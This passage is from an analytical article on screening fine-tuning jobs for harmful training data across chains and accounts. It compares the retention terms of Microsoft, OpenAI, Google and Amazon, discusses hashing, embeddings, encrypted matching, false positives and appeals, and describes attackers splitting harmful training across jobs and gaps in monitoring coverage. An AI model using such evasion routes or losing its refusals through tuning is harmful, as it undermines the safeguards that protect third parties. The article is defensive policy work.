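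When someone uses several providers, each company holds only part of the evidence. The American agencies recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and the services that pass requests between them correlate what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases its partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic attribute the campaigns. OpenAI shares indicators with other model providers. It also passed its findings from July to government channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

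The companies describe this sharing as concerning attempts to extract answers and reasoning from models, and don't mention fine-tuning jobs, training files or adapters. Some of the shared information would still help, because a list of fraudulent accounts, payment details or network addresses is useful whatever their owners were doing. But a customer with a clean payment record who uploads a harmful dataset wouldn't appear on such a list.

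The most practical addition would be for providers to share hashes of training examples from jobs they have confirmed as hostile. A company that received the hashes could check new files against them without seeing the text, and would compare each job with a short list instead of with every other job. Comparing 100,000 new jobs with 1,000 confirmed files makes 100 million pairs, so an error rate of one in a million would give about 100 false links, instead of about 5,000 from comparing all the new jobs with one another. Exact hashes would produce fewer still, as long as the list left out examples from public datasets.

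Such a list would help most among hosts that tune open-weight models, because a customer rejected by one company can take the same file to another. It would catch only people who reuse their examples, and privacy commitments would limit what a provider could put on it. Weight changes would be less useful to share, because a company can compare them only with jobs on the same root model, and few other companies have jobs on the same closed model.

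## What does screening across jobs cost honest customers?

To connect jobs, a provider usually has to keep some information from customers' training files. Those files may contain medical notes, legal drafts or unreleased source code, and some providers have promised to keep very little. A wrong result also harms honest customers, because pooling evidence can spread the error to other models and accounts.

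### What Microsoft's promises allow

Microsoft tells customers that it runs safety evaluations in private workspaces, each dedicated to one customer. It does not store training data for the evaluations and keeps only the verdict.

On a strict reading, Microsoft can't add up flags across jobs, because it discards the counts. It also can't look up an old test score or keep hashes of rejected examples to compare with later files. The private workspaces seem to rule out comparing two customers' files during an evaluation.

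Microsoft could still run several other checks. Under its data terms, an uploaded training file stays in the customer's own resource until the customer deletes it, so Microsoft could run a new evaluation on all the surviving files in a chain and keep only the verdict. It could also test the root and the newest model side by side, without needing an old score, and it can count how many of an account's models have failed. It could still link accounts through payment details, which are not training data.

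Comparing adapters across accounts is less clear-cut. Microsoft promises that a tuned model is available only to the customer who made it, and its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* extends the promise to other models that Microsoft hosts. The promise may not forbid an internal comparison, but customers could reasonably object to one they weren't told about.

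### Who keeps the training files

OpenAI keeps fine-tuning files and jobs until the customer deletes them, and a customer can set a file to expire automatically. Amazon's Bedrock keeps none of the training data after a job finishes, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. According to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, the original file stays in the customer's storage bucket, while AWS controls the bucket that holds the tuned model. Google also reads the dataset from a bucket the customer chooses, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

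| Provider | Where the training file is | How long it stays | Customer-held encryption key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | customer's Foundry resource | until the customer deletes it | optional |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's file store | until deletion or a set expiry date | optional, but not for tuning on images |
| Google | Cloud Storage bucket | customer decides | optional |
| Amazon | customer's storage bucket | customer decides; Bedrock keeps no copy | optional |

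At all four companies, then, a customer can remove the old files that a lineage check would reread. Amazon's terms are the most restrictive, because it promises to use fine-tuning data only for fine-tuning. Taken literally, that promise rules out comparing one customer's examples with another's, even while the job is running. Google's position is less clear, because Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* covers prompts, caches and agent sessions but not tuning datasets.

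OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for fine-tuning, which may include classifier results, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Thirty days is short for a chain of jobs, because the logs would rarely hold more than two jobs from a company that trains once a month. In the earlier example, a customer with a flag rate of 1.6% stood out only at the third job. If that customer trained monthly, OpenAI would rarely have all three jobs in its logs, and would have to screen the old files again to get the total.

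An Amazon Bedrock customer who holds the encryption key to a custom model can revoke it without deleting the model. Amazon then can't open the model to retest it as the ancestor of a later one. Amazon can't serve the model either, so it can do no harm while it is locked. But a copy can have a different key and stay in use, so Amazon would need to test the copy itself.

### What a provider could keep instead

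The least revealing record is a set of risk scores, such as the number of flags in a file and the share of harmful requests the model answered. A dozen numbers per job are enough to detect a slow build-up of flags or a loss of refusals since the root. The scores can still reveal something about a customer, for instance if a clinic's files have a high count for self-harm. They also miss patterns that run across files, and the provider can't recalculate old scores when it replaces the classifier or tell whether this month's ten flags came from the same lines as last month's.

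Hashes solve that last problem, and MinHash can also detect lightly edited copies, but neither reliably identifies paraphrases. Although a hash looks like a random number, someone who steals it can test guesses against it. If a training example follows a known template and the only unknown part is a nine-digit identity number, a modern graphics card can try all billion possibilities within seconds. MinHash may also store hashes of short runs of words, which are easier to guess than whole examples.

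The provider can protect the hashes by mixing a secret key into each one, so that a thief without the key can't test guesses. If the provider uses one key for all customers, it can still find the same example in two accounts. Using a separate key for each customer protects customers better and is enough for lineage screening, but the provider can then recognise repeats only within an account.

Providers can use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find similarities that hashes miss, such as paraphrases and often translations. Embeddings are also the most revealing of these records, because software can often reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding. This is less surprising given that an embedding of 1,536 numbers, at two bytes each, takes up about 3 kilobytes, as much as 500 words of English.

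Keeping only the average embedding of each file would reveal much less about the customer's data. But one unusual example among 1,000 moves the average by only a thousandth of its distance from the rest, so the provider would probably miss it. The provider also can't use embeddings to detect harm in a set of examples that are each harmless on their own.

Encrypted matching lets two companies find the examples they have in common without showing each other the rest. Suppose one company has an example x and the other has y. Both use the same function H, which turns an example into an element of a mathematical group where powers are easy to compute but hard to undo. The first company picks a secret number a and sends H(x)ᵃ, which the second raises to its own secret power b. The second company sends H(y)ᵇ, which the first raises to the power a. The results are

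H(x)ᵃᵇ and H(y)ᵇᵃ,

which agree if x and y are the same and otherwise almost never do. The companies still learn roughly how many examples the other has, and a dishonest participant could enter guesses to find out whether the other holds them. The method also misses whatever the underlying hashes miss. It would be most useful for the shared list of confirmed hostile examples suggested earlier. It adds less within one company, whose computers have to read the plain text anyway to train on it.

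### Leaving the data with the customer

AI companies have already had this argument about prompts. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. It did so because some attacks become visible only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. OpenAI also says it needs some context over time, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), but it proposed a different way to get it.

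OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that keeps content on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with a key that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents a similar system that Anthropic worked on with more than 100 customers. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for the storage.

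Both systems monitor how people use models, and OpenAI lists fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for zero retention and for private retention with the new processing. But the same design could work for lineage screening. The customer would keep every file in the chain, and an automated auditor would read them together. The provider would receive only the result and a hash of each file, which it would need to detect whether the customer had replaced one.

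The design works less well for screening across accounts. If two accounts each produced a low-severity alert in the same category, OpenAI would have little reason to connect them. Anthropic sends its flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. That makes sense for a bank worried about stolen credentials, but a customer who was deliberately splitting harmful training across jobs would receive the flags about their own jobs.

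### When the check is wrong

Complaints on OpenAI's forum give some idea of what a wrongful block is like. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that the same file failed with GPT-4.1, its two smaller versions and all the GPT-4o models, and asked OpenAI for an explanation. Another post in the thread was a complaint about spending time and money on a dataset that was blocked a month later.

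The dataset in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* passed once and later failed. It paired questions about data with plans for analysing that data. The reply announcing OpenAI's update advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job. Nobody can calculate an error rate from such threads, because customers whose jobs go smoothly have little reason to post and outsiders can't inspect the files.

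When a provider screens each job separately, a false flag delays one job, but with lineage screening it could affect a whole chain. Suppose a provider wrongly flags one job in a chain of twelve and withdraws that job's model and every model built on it. If the mistake is equally likely at any point in the chain, the customer loses 6.5 models on average. The customer may be using only the newest model, but they also lose some of the older versions they could have gone back to.

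A faulty update to the test could do more damage. If the provider reran the new test on existing models, many that had worked for months could fail on the same day. The provider can guard against this by first trying each new version on models that reviewers have already cleared. If many of those fail, the test is probably at fault.

Linking accounts spreads mistakes further. Take the agency that builds assistants for 40 shops, and suppose each shop orders one harmless job. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

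1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

If one flag froze every account in the group, each shop's risk of losing its service would rise from 1% to 33%, even though the provider was right to link the accounts. Some links will also be wrong, so a customer could lose a model because of a stranger's file.

### Appeals and milder penalties

An appeal needs evidence that someone can examine again, so keeping a small record can protect honest customers too. If the provider kept only a failing verdict, it can't tell whether its classifier misread the file. The customer can upload the file again, but the provider needs a hash of the original to confirm that it is the same file.

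In its published sample rejection messages, Microsoft tells customers to fix or review their data and resubmit the job. That doesn't help a customer whose data has nothing wrong with it. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI lets customers choose to share relevant content when they appeal. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

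Providers can take smaller steps before suspending a customer. Under an older version of Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring policy, staff might ask a customer for clarification, and Google could suspend a customer who didn't address the problem or whose abuse was severe or recurring. Microsoft may ask a customer who has opted out of human review to turn it back on. For fine-tuning, a provider could at first hold back only the new model, leave the previous one running and ask what the data is for. If the answer didn't settle the matter, a reviewer could read the flagged examples. A link to a suspicious account should lead to this kind of review, but shouldn't be enough on its own to justify a block.

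The review work seems manageable. In the earlier example, an audit flagged about 1,055 of 100,000 jobs, nearly all of them harmless. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 530 hours, or roughly a third of a person's working year. It may be harder to find reviewers who understand protein data or Kashmiri, and to persuade customers to let them read the files. Anthropic's rules for retained prompts would be a good starting point. Under them, only a small group of approved reviewers can see the content, through a controlled route such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

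### Are the costs worth accepting?

The people a harmful model might hurt are often not the provider's customers and never agreed to its terms, which is a strong reason to ask customers to accept some inconvenience. The loss of privacy can also be small. A provider already handles each file in plain text during training, and AWS warns that tuned models can reproduce some of their training data. Keeping a few scores and keyed hashes adds little risk compared with storing those models. Screening also benefits honest customers. For example, a provider that compares a pharmacy's assistant with the root can warn the pharmacy that the assistant has stopped refusing harmful requests before a patient finds out. And if a provider can't control the risk, it may stop offering fine-tuning, which would hurt those customers more than the screening does.

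The argument against screening across jobs is that it would certainly burden honest customers, for speculative benefits. Nobody has publicly documented a divided fine-tuning campaign, and an attacker facing stricter checks can download an open-weight model, while an honest hospital or bank may have no alternative. Anthropic found that the businesses it consulted generally understood the reason for data retention, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required it. False alarms would also repeatedly affect the same honest customers, such as security firms.

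Smaller customers may also get less privacy. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement from its ordinary prompt logging, while customers on its standard terms must apply for an exception. For models it designates as "Advanced AI", it logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. The *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* applies its stricter rules regardless of the customer's earlier choices. These terms concern prompts, but a provider could easily end up with similar exemptions for training records.

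Restricting who may fine-tune would avoid much of this. A provider that has verified each customer has less need to compare everyone's files, and an attacker can't simply open ten more accounts. There may be few enough customers for people to check them all. A Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, wrote that hundreds of customers had used tuned versions of those two models. Spending an hour checking each of 500 customers would take about as long as reviewing the 1,055 flagged jobs, and nobody would have to read the customers' training data.

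Restricted access shuts out students, independent researchers and new companies that have no track record, even if their data is harmless. Some of them have no good substitute for fine-tuning. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who creates characters with a tuned GPT-4.1 said that prompts and retrieved documents weren't enough to produce a consistent personality. Restricting access also doesn't protect against stolen accounts or fine-tuning that accidentally makes a model stop refusing harmful requests.

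For the most capable closed models, restricting access and testing every new model against its root still seem the better first step. The test needs no old training data, so it affects customers' privacy little. Keeping embeddings or shared-key hashes to match files across accounts is harder to justify until someone finds a divided campaign or shows that such matching would catch one.
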